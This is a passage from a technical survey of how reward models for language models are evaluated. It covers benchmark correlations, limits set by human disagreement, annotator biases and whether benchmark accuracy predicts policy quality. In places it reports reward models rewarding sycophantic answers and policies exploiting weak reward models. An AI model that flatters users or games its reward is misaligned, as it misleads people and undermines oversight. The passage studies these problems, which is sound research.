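Skywork's developers trained the V2 series, in several sizes, on 26 million pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. The 8-billion-parameter model built on Qwen3 scored 70.1 on the hard setting, and its Llama counterpart scored 86.5. Land and Bikel found that the Llama model matched wrong labels about twice as often as other reward models did, so 70 is a more cautious estimate of the new data's effect than 93.5. However, the two base models differ, and both reward models could have been trained on related prompts.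 New items in the same nine-way format would show how much of the remaining gain comes from judgement.

### A test on legal questions

Specialised benchmarks offer new items, and some reveal weaknesses that a general test misses. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 preference pairs on legal tasks in Chinese, from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. About 30 language models wrote the answers. Legal annotators wrote a rubric for each task, and fixed rules or a language model then scored the answers. The team formed pairs in which the chosen answer scored at least 10% higher than the rejected one and ranked in the top half. Annotators checked every pair, and the team discarded those where the annotators disagreed with the automatic label.

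Six models appear both here and in the published RewardBench 2 table. An asterisk marks a language model used as a judge.

| Model | RewardBench 2 | LegalRewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro* | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash* | 77.7 | 78.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 72.8 | 68.9 |

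A random guess is more likely to be right on the legal pairs than on RewardBench 2's sets of four answers, so only the models' rankings can be compared. The leader on RewardBench 2 ranks fifth of the six models on the legal pairs, and the correlation between the two columns is only about 0.3. The best judge in the full legal results, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 86.9.

Language is a more likely explanation for the Llama model's fall than memorization of the public benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.4 and Qwen3-8B scored 75.7 when used as plain judges on the legal pairs. The Skywork reward models built on them each scored about 3 points higher, so their order follows that of the underlying language models. A developer who chose a reward model for Chinese legal work by its RewardBench 2 ranking would still have chosen badly.

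As a judge on the legal tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91.8 on legal knowledge but only about 82 on both extracting information from documents and judging drafts. When Huang and colleagues added a reference answer to the input, Qwen3-14B's overall score rose from 77.8 to 86.1. Much of its difficulty therefore seems to come from not knowing the correct answer, rather than from comparing two answers.

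Unlike RM-Bench, LegalRewardBench doesn't control for length. Its chosen answers are a third longer than the rejected ones on average, and nearly twice as long in tasks such as predicting a court's sentence. A bias towards longer answers would help a reward model here and hurt it on RM-Bench's hard setting.

### Correlations among 17 reward models

Malik and colleagues measured agreement between benchmarks more directly by running 17 of their own reward models on RewardBench 2, the first RewardBench, RM-Bench and the two parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), one based on human votes and the other on checked answers. The correlations ranged from 0.89 to 0.98, where 1 would mean that scores on one benchmark rise in exact proportion to scores on the other.

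However, the researchers deliberately trained three of the 17 models on flipped preferences, which reward the worse answer. The right-hand column gives the correlations without those three models, recalculated from the published scores.

| Pair of benchmarks | All 17 models | Without the 3 bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 and RewardBench | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.78 |
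| RewardBench 2 and PPE correctness | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 and PPE human preference | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| RewardBench and RM-Bench | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| RewardBench and PPE correctness | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| RewardBench and PPE human preference | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| RM-Bench and PPE correctness | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| RM-Bench and PPE human preference | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| PPE correctness and PPE human preference | 0.93 | 0.63 |

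The three bad models scored 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1 on RewardBench 2, while the other 14 scored between 49.8 and 72.6. Almost any working benchmark will put a model that scores 6.1 at the bottom. Points far from the average strongly affect a correlation, so a few such models can push it close to 1 even if the benchmarks disagree about all the others. Developers choose among reasonably good models, so the right-hand column is more relevant to them.

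The lower figures are rough. Leaving out the worst models narrows the range of scores, which usually lowers a correlation even between benchmarks that agree. With only 14 models left, a measured correlation of 0.46 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8, and six of the 14 share both their base model and their training data. All 17 models also come from one laboratory and one training method, so the benchmarks might agree less on reward models from different developers.

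The benchmarks disagree most clearly on human preference. One of the models trained on flipped preferences scored 62.2 on the PPE human votes, higher than six of the 14 normally trained models. On RewardBench 2, that model scored 41.4, while one of those six scored 68.5.

Even a true correlation of 0.98 between benchmarks would not show that they measure the right thing. Some of the agreement between RM-Bench and the first RewardBench comes from shared prompts. Benchmarks also share methods, such as planted errors and labels from language models, so they miss the same flaws in reward models. If two benchmarks tested safety only with requests that should be refused, as RewardBench 2 does, a reward model that always favoured refusals would get a perfect safety score on both. Finding such flaws requires evidence from outside the benchmarks, such as human judgement or the quality of the policy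 trained with the reward model.

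## How closely can a reward model agree with human judgements?

Most reward models learn from human choices, so an obvious test is to compare their choices with people's. But people often disagree with one another, and when two people choose different answers, no model can match both. This limits how accurate a model can be against human labels, often to well below 100%.

### The ceiling set by disagreement

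Suppose that on every pair in a test set, 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B. A reward model does best by scoring A higher every time. If each label comes from one randomly chosen person, the model matches it 70% of the time, and it could do better only with information about that person. Two randomly chosen people agree on only 58% of pairs (0.7² + 0.3²). A reward model can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other.

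Collecting more labels per pair raises the highest accuracy a model can reach. In the same example, a majority of three people prefers A on 78% of pairs, and a majority of five does on 84%. If the test keeps only the pairs on which three people were unanimous, a perfect model matches 93% of the labels. An accuracy of 70%, which is the best possible score on single labels, would therefore be poor on the unanimous pairs.

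People agree much more on some real pairs than on others. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows one pair of summaries that split the annotators 11 to 11 and another on which they all agreed.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured agreement in two large datasets whose publishers had previously released only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the answers in each of 10,000 pairs and could mark a slight preference, a significant one or a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of each answer in 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two answers' ratings served as the preference. A weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.268 for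 MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

A pair counts as contested here if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. Annotators had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

Reward models score about as low on these labels as such disagreement would suggest. Bradley-Terry models with 8 billion parameters, trained on each dataset's majority labels, matched individual annotators 66.3% of the time on MultiPref and 68.3% on HelpSteer2. Two larger public reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored 65.1% and 63.8% on MultiPref, but neither was trained on its labels.

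Accuracy reaches a similar plateau on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of crowdworkers' choices between chatbot answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) describes a simple logistic regression that predicted those choices from 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or empathetic. Its accuracy was 71.3%, compared with about 72% for a reward model with 52 billion parameters. The labels probably limit both predictors, since they are so different yet perform about equally well, though they might also share a weakness.

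### Carelessness, ambiguity and taste

Better annotators or more labels can reduce the effect of careless mistakes, and clearer prompts can remove ambiguity, but none of these will make people with different tastes choose the same answer.

Zhang and colleagues read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and listed the reasons annotators disagreed. Three of them then labelled another 50 pairs from each, often giving a pair more than one cause. The most common cause was a difference in length, which appeared in 38% of the contested pairs from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. For example, one model wrote 356 words on whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and another wrote 53. Formatting played a part in 20% and 32% of pairs, and an underspecified prompt in 20% and 22%. One such prompt says only "Pretend you are a postgresql server", and one answer describes a database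 server while the other just prints a command prompt. Factual errors and other faults appeared in 14% and 24%.

The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes, but they inferred the causes by reading the answers. Annotators may disagree about two answers of different lengths because they prefer different lengths, or because some had no real preference and picked one anyway. Distinguishing between these explanations requires asking the same person to compare the answers twice.

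In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 cases in PRISM, an existing collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, where one person had rated two nearly identical items. In 20% of these cases, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt and answer were exactly the same. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of these involved no real opinion, 14 a preference formed on the spot, 4 a misreading or confusion about the task, and only one a genuine but unsettled view. The breakdown covers only people who had contradicted themselves, so we can't infer from it how common each cause is among all labels. It also covers only ratings, and people may be more consistent when they choose between two answers.

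Inconsistent annotators can also shift the combined label in one direction. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The link between consistency and higher ratings could partly come from how people use the scale, because someone who rates almost everything near the top will look consistent whatever they think. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing these annotators yields a better reward model.

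Some disagreement arises only because people have to choose one best answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysian participants accept any number of answers. Their example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. For each of 107 prompts, three participants judged three answers. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers each had majority approval.

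That figure is weaker evidence of consensus than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers that a majority accepted. The study does show that people often find several answers acceptable. When they have to choose one, a small difference in style may decide the label.

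Developers who clean preference data try to remove errors but keep differences in taste. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out labels that contradict each other but keeps differences of degree, such as when two annotators agree that one answer is good but disagree on whether the other is "normal" or "bad". Neither this rule nor a majority vote can detect an annotator who is consistent but understood the question differently. For example, one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

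### What reward models do on contested pairs

A reward model could reflect disagreement between people by giving the two answers similar scores. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a 70–30 split corresponds to a gap of only 0.85 between the scores. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small gaps identify contested pairs. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair on which people agreed, so guessing yields 0.5.

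The Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's made the models less confident overall, but they still scored worse than guessing, at 0.438 and 0.489. Language models used as judges were no better. One judge, which was allowed to call a tie, named a winner in 73.8% of the contested pairs in MultiPref and 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed.

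Training on such scores rewards a policy about as much for taking one side of a contested question as for giving an answer nearly everyone prefers. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models to predict both an average score and a spread for each answer. Accuracy stayed about the same, at 66.4% and 68.4%, while the AUROC rose to 0.615 and 0.582, which still leaves many contested pairs undetected. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) applies the same idea to four datasets with several labels per pair.

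*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the paper on the leading model on RewardBench 2, reports that some preferences remained ill-defined or non-universal even under a structured labelling protocol, and questions whether a single reward model can capture the full range of preferences.

### Length, confidence and agreement with the user

When most annotators share a bias, they agree on the wrong label. A reward model that learns the bias then scores higher against human labels than one that avoids it.

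Length is the best-known example, although annotators who choose the longer answer may be choosing the more useful one. To separate length from usefulness, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For length, one short sentence about the benefits of exercise became a long one full of unrequested detail. The other features were list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice was taken as the human judgement.

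The tested models scored the wordier version higher about 60% of the time. Averaged across the five features, the exaggerated feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. On average, people slightly disliked these features when little else changed, although the figure for length alone may differ. Reward models tended to score responses with these features higher, so length is apparently not the only feature they overweight. Some of the mismatch between models and people is probably chance, because a vote of three people is noisy.

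A confident tone affects whether people notice mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and hid the instruction from the annotators. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the answers, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers were. The researchers themselves then checked 300 examples for each type of error.

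Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also found more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness and perceived quality had a correlation of 0.68, but this could be because good answers sound more confident. The comparison with the researchers' checks is stronger evidence of bias, though the researchers knew what they were testing and so were not neutral judges.

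A third bias favours sycophantic answers, which agree with the user even when the user is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, crowdworkers without internet access chose between an answer that corrected a misconception and a persuasive one that endorsed it. The study covered 266 misconceptions, and five people judged each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 gave the sycophantic answer the higher score 45% of the time.

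Those crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves. People may be easier to persuade when the answer is about their own behavior. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers higher for quality and trust. They also became more convinced that they were right in a conflict with another person and less willing to repair the relationship.

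A newer analysis suggests that ordinary preference data show only a modest preference for answers that agree with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how strongly answers agreed with users' claims in three datasets. The share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user exceeded the share in which it agreed less by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

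Much of this preference is reasonable, because users are often right. For valid factual claims, the difference was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The bias depends heavily on who labels the data and what they are asked to judge. Even a dataset in which agreement is mostly justified could train a reward model to reward agreement for its own sake.

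### Votes, model labels or checked answers

Benchmark builders must decide what makes an answer right. Human votes cover qualities that are hard to check, such as tone and usefulness, and one half of Preference Proxy Evaluations uses votes from Chatbot Arena. But votes have the ceiling and biases described above, and they give too little weight to factual accuracy. Hosking and colleagues compared overall quality ratings with separately marked errors and found that unjustified refusals lowered the ratings most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect.

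Labels from a language model are cheaper, but they reflect one judge's preferences instead of many people's. Zhang and colleagues examined contested pairs in which one answer complied with a request and the other refused. The judge preferred the compliant answer in 68% of them and the refusal in 18%. On ambiguous prompts, it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to those that asked the user what they meant. Either approach can be sensible, but a reward model that favours asking will lose points on a benchmark labelled this way.

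Checking correctness, as most of RewardBench 2 does, largely avoids this problem. The right answer to a sum doesn't depend on who reads it, so apart from wrong labels, the highest possible score is close to 100%. But such a benchmark omits much of what people disagree about, such as how long an answer about necklaces should be. Scores in the mid-80s on RewardBench 2 and in the mid-60s on MultiPref therefore don't measure the same ability.

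### A benchmark built around individual users

If people want different things, a benchmark can also define the right answer separately for each user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this for 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society. The questions come from LaMP-QA, a dataset that includes each user's earlier questions and a rubric of about five points the user wants an answer to cover.

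Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers to each question. It used the rubric to write the chosen answer and had instructions to avoid the rubric's requirements in the rejected one. For one question about a problem at work, the rubric requires advice on communicating with a supervisor. The chosen answer encourages a planned conversation, while the rejected one covers only technical matters. Five annotators then rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the team regenerated those with problems. Across the three subjects, chosen answers averaged between 4.84 and 4.93 on the personal rubrics, and rejected ones between 1.44 and 1.49.

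Ma and colleagues say that the two answers differ only in how well they suit the user, but their own ratings also show a smaller difference in general quality. Helpfulness averaged 4.89 to 4.97 for the chosen answers and 4.30 to 4.55 for the rejected ones. Simple classifiers given only style features, such as sentence length or the frequency of common function words, identified the chosen answer 61 to 65% of the time.

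These differences matter because the main test gives the reward model no information about the user. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored between 72.4% and 75.9% depending on the subject. The best dedicated reward model, InternLM2-7B, scored between 66.0% and 75.0%. Without a profile, a model can beat chance only by recognising what most users would want or by picking up other differences between the answers. The main scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model adapts to a particular person.

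Given both the rubric and the user's profile, Gemini 3 Flash scored between 97.8% and 99.1%. This shows that a model can reliably predict the labels when it has the criteria, although the same model wrote the answers to fit them. Inferring the criteria is harder. Adding a user's earlier questions directly to the input lowered the accuracy of standard reward models. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above the original level, when a separate model first turned the history into a predicted rubric.

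The team also tested whether a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts how well it works in use. They used six reward models either to pick the best of 16 answers from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small policy, or to train that policy with PPO. A larger Qwen model then scored the results against the users' rubrics. The table gives averages over the three subjects. Without a reward model, the policy scored 0.136.

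| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy (%) | Best-of-16 score | PPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9 | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5 | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 66.9 | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 66.8 | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9 | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4 | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. The two older personalised test sets in the comparison reached at most 0.09 and 0.14. Six models from two families are too few to support Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. If the rankings were unrelated, chance would produce correlations at least this high about a third of the time for best-of-N and a quarter of the time for PPO. The team points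 out that each accuracy uses roughly a thousand pairs per subject, which makes the accuracies precise but doesn't change the fact that each correlation uses only six points.

One reward model, InternLM2-1.8B, strongly affects the result. It scored close to chance on the benchmark but came second in both practical tests. Without it, the correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9, although five models are too few to establish a strong link either. The PPO runs also had no KL penalty, and two of the six policies ended up worse than the untrained one. Some of the differences in the last column may reflect how well each reward model held up under optimisation without this penalty, which a test on fixed pairs doesn't measure.

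## Does a higher benchmark score give a better policy?

Ma and colleagues' six reward models were too few to show whether benchmark accuracy carries over to practice. A stronger test uses many reward models to train or sample the same policy, keeps everything else fixed, and checks whether the more accurate ones lead to better results. Each reward model needs its own training run, so these experiments are expensive and mostly small. Three groups published such a test in 2024, and Malik and colleagues added another in 2025 to find out how well RewardBench 2 scores predict these results.

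### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each model. They then treated each model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. A proxy's accuracy was the share of RewardBench pairs on which it agreed with the gold model.

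The same Llama model served as the policy. The researchers optimised it against each reward model, both with best-of-N sampling and with PPO, and measured how much of the possible improvement each proxy delivered:

share of gain = (J(proxy) − J(start)) / (J(gold) − J(start)).

J is the average gold reward of a policy. J(start) refers to the untrained policy, J(proxy) to the policy optimised against the proxy, and J(gold) to the policy optimised against the gold model with the same settings. A value of 1 means the proxy worked as well as the gold model, and a negative value means it made the policy worse.

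More accurate proxies generally produced more of the gain. The correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO, so accuracy explained a little over half of the variation under best-of-N and about 40% under PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies.

Simple noise would not produce such differences. Suppose that a proxy's score is the gold reward plus independent noise, that both follow normal distributions, and that ρ is the correlation between proxy and gold. The chance that the proxy ranks two random answers in the same order as the gold model is then

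accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

and on average a fraction ρ² of any increase in the proxy score is a real increase in gold reward. At 60% accuracy, about 10% of the apparent gain is real. At 75% accuracy half of it is, and at 90% accuracy about 90%. Under these assumptions, two proxies with the same accuracy would do equally well.

Wen and colleagues calculated this relationship numerically and compared it with their best-of-N results. Some combinations were far from the predicted curve. The gold reward hardly fell, even under heavy optimisation, when the gold model was trained on clean labels, but it fell for nearly every proxy when the gold model was trained with 15% of the labels flipped. Gao and colleagues had pointed out that well-behaved noise can't cause a fall, so these proxies had some other fault that their accuracy didn't reveal.

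The researchers also looked for test sets that would better predict the outcome. Sampling the test answers from the policy itself did not consistently improve the prediction. The quality of the answers mattered more. For PPO, the most informative pairs matched a very good answer with a middling one, while for best-of-N they matched a middling answer with a poor one. This fits how the two methods work, because PPO pushes the policy further towards high-scoring answers.

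With best-of-N, accuracy predicted the gain better when the benchmark pairs and the prompts covered the same subject. Accuracy on mathematical pairs had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the gain on mathematical prompts, whereas the correlation for accuracy on other subjects was at most 0.34. With PPO, the correlation for mathematics was only 0.15, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt also changes the policy's answers to others. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the overall rank correlations slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO.

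These ten reward models differed mainly in how many wrong labels they were trained on, and they and the policy all shared a base model. Reward models from different developers also differ in training data, base model and biases, so accuracy may be a weaker predictor for them. The 90 combinations reuse the same ten models, so they are weaker evidence than 90 independent results would be.

### The accuracy paradox

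Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that high reward-model accuracy can even harm the policy. They trained T5 language models with fewer than a billion parameters to give long answers to ambiguous factual questions. The reward models were also small, with separate ones for relevance, factuality and completeness. They were built on Longformer, a network designed for long texts.

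Chen and colleagues varied the accuracy of reward models by training them for different numbers of steps. Accuracy ranged from 49 to 69% for relevance, from 64 to 77% for factuality and from 44 to 70% for completeness. After PPO, reward models of moderate accuracy produced the best policies for all three qualities and all three policy sizes. The researchers suggest that the most accurate reward models led the policies to overfit.

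This is hard to accept because three other reward models judged the outcome, with accuracies of 69.6% for relevance, 77.8% for factuality and 70.9% for completeness. These judges were scarcely better than the best reward models under test. A policy could improve in ways that such a judge failed to detect, and score lower as a result.

The paper also focuses on the best policies among many runs. If accuracy made no difference above a certain level, chance would decide which run was best, and that run would often come from the middle of the accuracy range. The proposed explanation changes with the task. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the one that produced the best policy gave higher and more variable scores for relevance, higher and steadier scores for factuality, and lower but more variable scores for completeness. Chen and colleagues interpreted each pattern as suited to its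 task, but only after seeing the results.

The study gives a reason not to choose a reward model by accuracy alone. It is weak evidence that developers should prefer a less accurate one, and its authors acknowledge that they used only one dataset, one type of reward model and small policies.

### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Human judgements of the finished policies would avoid the problem of unreliable judges. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) collected such judgements and used them to learn which measurements of a reward model are worth making. The resulting benchmark is PPE.

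The human part contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models. The answers come from 20 models, and the prompts cover more than 121 languages. The other part has 2,555 prompts from five established tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Each prompt comes with 32 answers from the same model, and a program or an answer key determines which are correct. The researchers left out most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, because these are of little use for measuring a reward model's ability to choose.

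PPE applies twelve metrics to a reward model. Seven of them use the human votes:

- Accuracy is the share of individual votes that the reward model predicts.
- Spearman and Kendall correlations compare its ranking of the 20 models with the ranking based on people's votes, and a third correlation compares the models' win rates.
- Separability, confidence agreement and the Brier score measure whether its ranking of the models is suitably confident.

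The remaining five metrics use the checked answers. Two measure how well the reward model separates correct answers from incorrect ones, by pairwise accuracy and by the area under the ROC curve. The other three measure the quality of the answer the model picks as the number of candidates rises from 1 to 32: the best result, the final result, and the average error compared with a perfect choice. On the coding test, many reward models chose worse answers when given more candidates, which is overoptimisation on a small scale.

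To see which metrics matter, Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts and ranked them with each reward model. The top-ranked answer became the chosen answer, and one from a randomly selected position in the ranking became the rejected answer. They used DPO to train one policy on each reward model's pairs, then entered the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models in Chatbot Arena, where they collected 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

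The table shows the results. The untrained policy had an Arena score of 1178, and the margins of error are about 10 points either way.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes (%) | Accuracy on checked answers (%) | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 64 | 1200 |
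| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 60.6 | 61 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 61 | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models, including Nemotron, by far the largest, gave no improvement over the untrained policy. The best and worst policies differ by 44 points on the Arena scale, which means that people would prefer the best to the worst in about 56% of direct comparisons.

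Accuracy on the human votes predicted these scores best. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their evaluations, rising to 0.80 when they judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories of prompt. They think the weakest categories matter because a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is poor. On the checked answers, average accuracy and the area under the ROC curve also predicted the scores fairly well, and mathematics was the most informative subject.

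Correlations between whole rankings of models were nearly useless for predicting policy quality. For example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 models almost exactly as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95, yet it predicted only 56.6% of individual votes and did not improve the policy. Errors on individual answers can cancel out in a ranking based on thousands of answers, but training uses the score of each answer. LMArena's summary of the work, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, therefore suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and rank correlation to choose a judge that compares finished models.

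Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the outcome. The researchers had picked popular reward models with high RewardBench scores, so the comparison covers only the upper end of the benchmark and doesn't show how models with very low scores would have done. But developers who used RewardBench scores to choose among the leading models in 2024 would have chosen badly.

### How firm is the PPE result?

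Nine policies are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. Recalculated from the published figures, the correlation between overall accuracy on the human votes and the Arena score is 0.71, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Most of the correlation comes from the two Athene models, and without them it falls to 0.28 among the other seven. Several of the paper's authors had also developed Athene, although the voters didn't know which policy they were judging.

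Choosing the best of many metrics adds to the uncertainty. The paper correlates its metrics in every category with the same nine outcomes, which gives roughly 80 correlations. If a metric had no relation to the outcomes, its correlation would still be above 0.67 or below −0.67 about one time in twenty. Many of the 80 correlations overlap, so they aren't independent, but the highest probably still overstates how well that metric would predict new policies.

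PPE also had an advantage over RewardBench. Most of the training prompts came from the same collection of Chatbot Arena conversations as PPE's human votes, and users of the same website judged the policies. If these users share a taste for a certain style, a reward model that favours that style will score well on the benchmark and also produce policies that the users rate highly. A baseline that favours longer answers predicted 59.8% of the votes, a higher share than three of the nine reward models. When the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for style, the predictive value of the human votes fell slightly, while that of the checked answers stayed the same.

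Using DPO also limits what the experiment can show about other training methods. Each reward model judged a fixed set of answers once, before training. With PPO, the reward model keeps scoring new answers from the policy during training, so the policy has more chances to produce answers that the reward model scores wrongly. Frick and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that their results apply to the base model and training method they used.

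### Best-of-16 with 113 reward models

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 with best-of-N and PPO. For best-of-N, they sampled 16 answers to each prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Ai2's Tulu assistant trained only on example answers. The prompts came from seven standard evaluations covering mathematics, code, general reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and chat. They then calculated the policy's results when each of 113 reward models chose the answers.

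The average result across the seven evaluations correlated at 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. Of the benchmark's domains, Factuality was the best predictor, and Math was especially predictive of results in mathematics and coding. Focus and Ties correlated less strongly with the results, but none of the evaluations directly tests the abilities they measure.

A correlation over 113 reward models is much more precise than one over nine, but these 113 varied widely in quality, which tends to raise the correlation. The paper also gives best-of-16 results for each of the 17 reward models that the team later used with PPO. Without the three trained on flipped preferences, the correlation is 0.65. Two reward models with benchmark scores of 66 and 67 did worse at picking answers than several that scored between 55 and 60. A reward model can therefore score ten points higher on RewardBench 2 and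 still do worse, even at best-of-N.

The result also depends on the policy. The researchers chose Tulu 3 8B SFT because it was weaker than others they had tried, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Too many of the stronger models' 16 answers were correct, which left the reward models little to choose between, and results on the different evaluations no longer correlated. The figure of 0.87 therefore applies when a policy's answers vary a good deal in quality. A strong policy might produce similar variation on harder tasks, but the experiment didn't test this.

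### PPO with 17 reward models

Malik and colleagues trained the same starting Tulu policy in separate PPO runs with 17 of their own reward models. They used prompts from the Tulu preference mixture and a KL penalty weight of β = 0.05, and scored each resulting policy by its average on nine standard evaluations. The starting policy scored 54.1. A version of Tulu trained with DPO, on the Tulu preference data that most of these reward models also used, scored 60.3.

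The best-of-16 and PPO columns below use different sets of evaluations, so only figures within the same column are comparable.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on Tulu pairs or on both mixtures | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
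| Built on Tulu, trained on Skywork pairs only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The nine reward models in the top row match the policy in both base model and training prompts. Their benchmark scores span almost 19 points, but the policies trained with them score nearly the same. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score (49.8) produced a policy that scored 60.2, and the one with the highest (68.5) produced a policy that scored 59.8. The earlier paper *Unpacking DPO and PPO* also found that reward models with different accuracies did about equally well in PPO.

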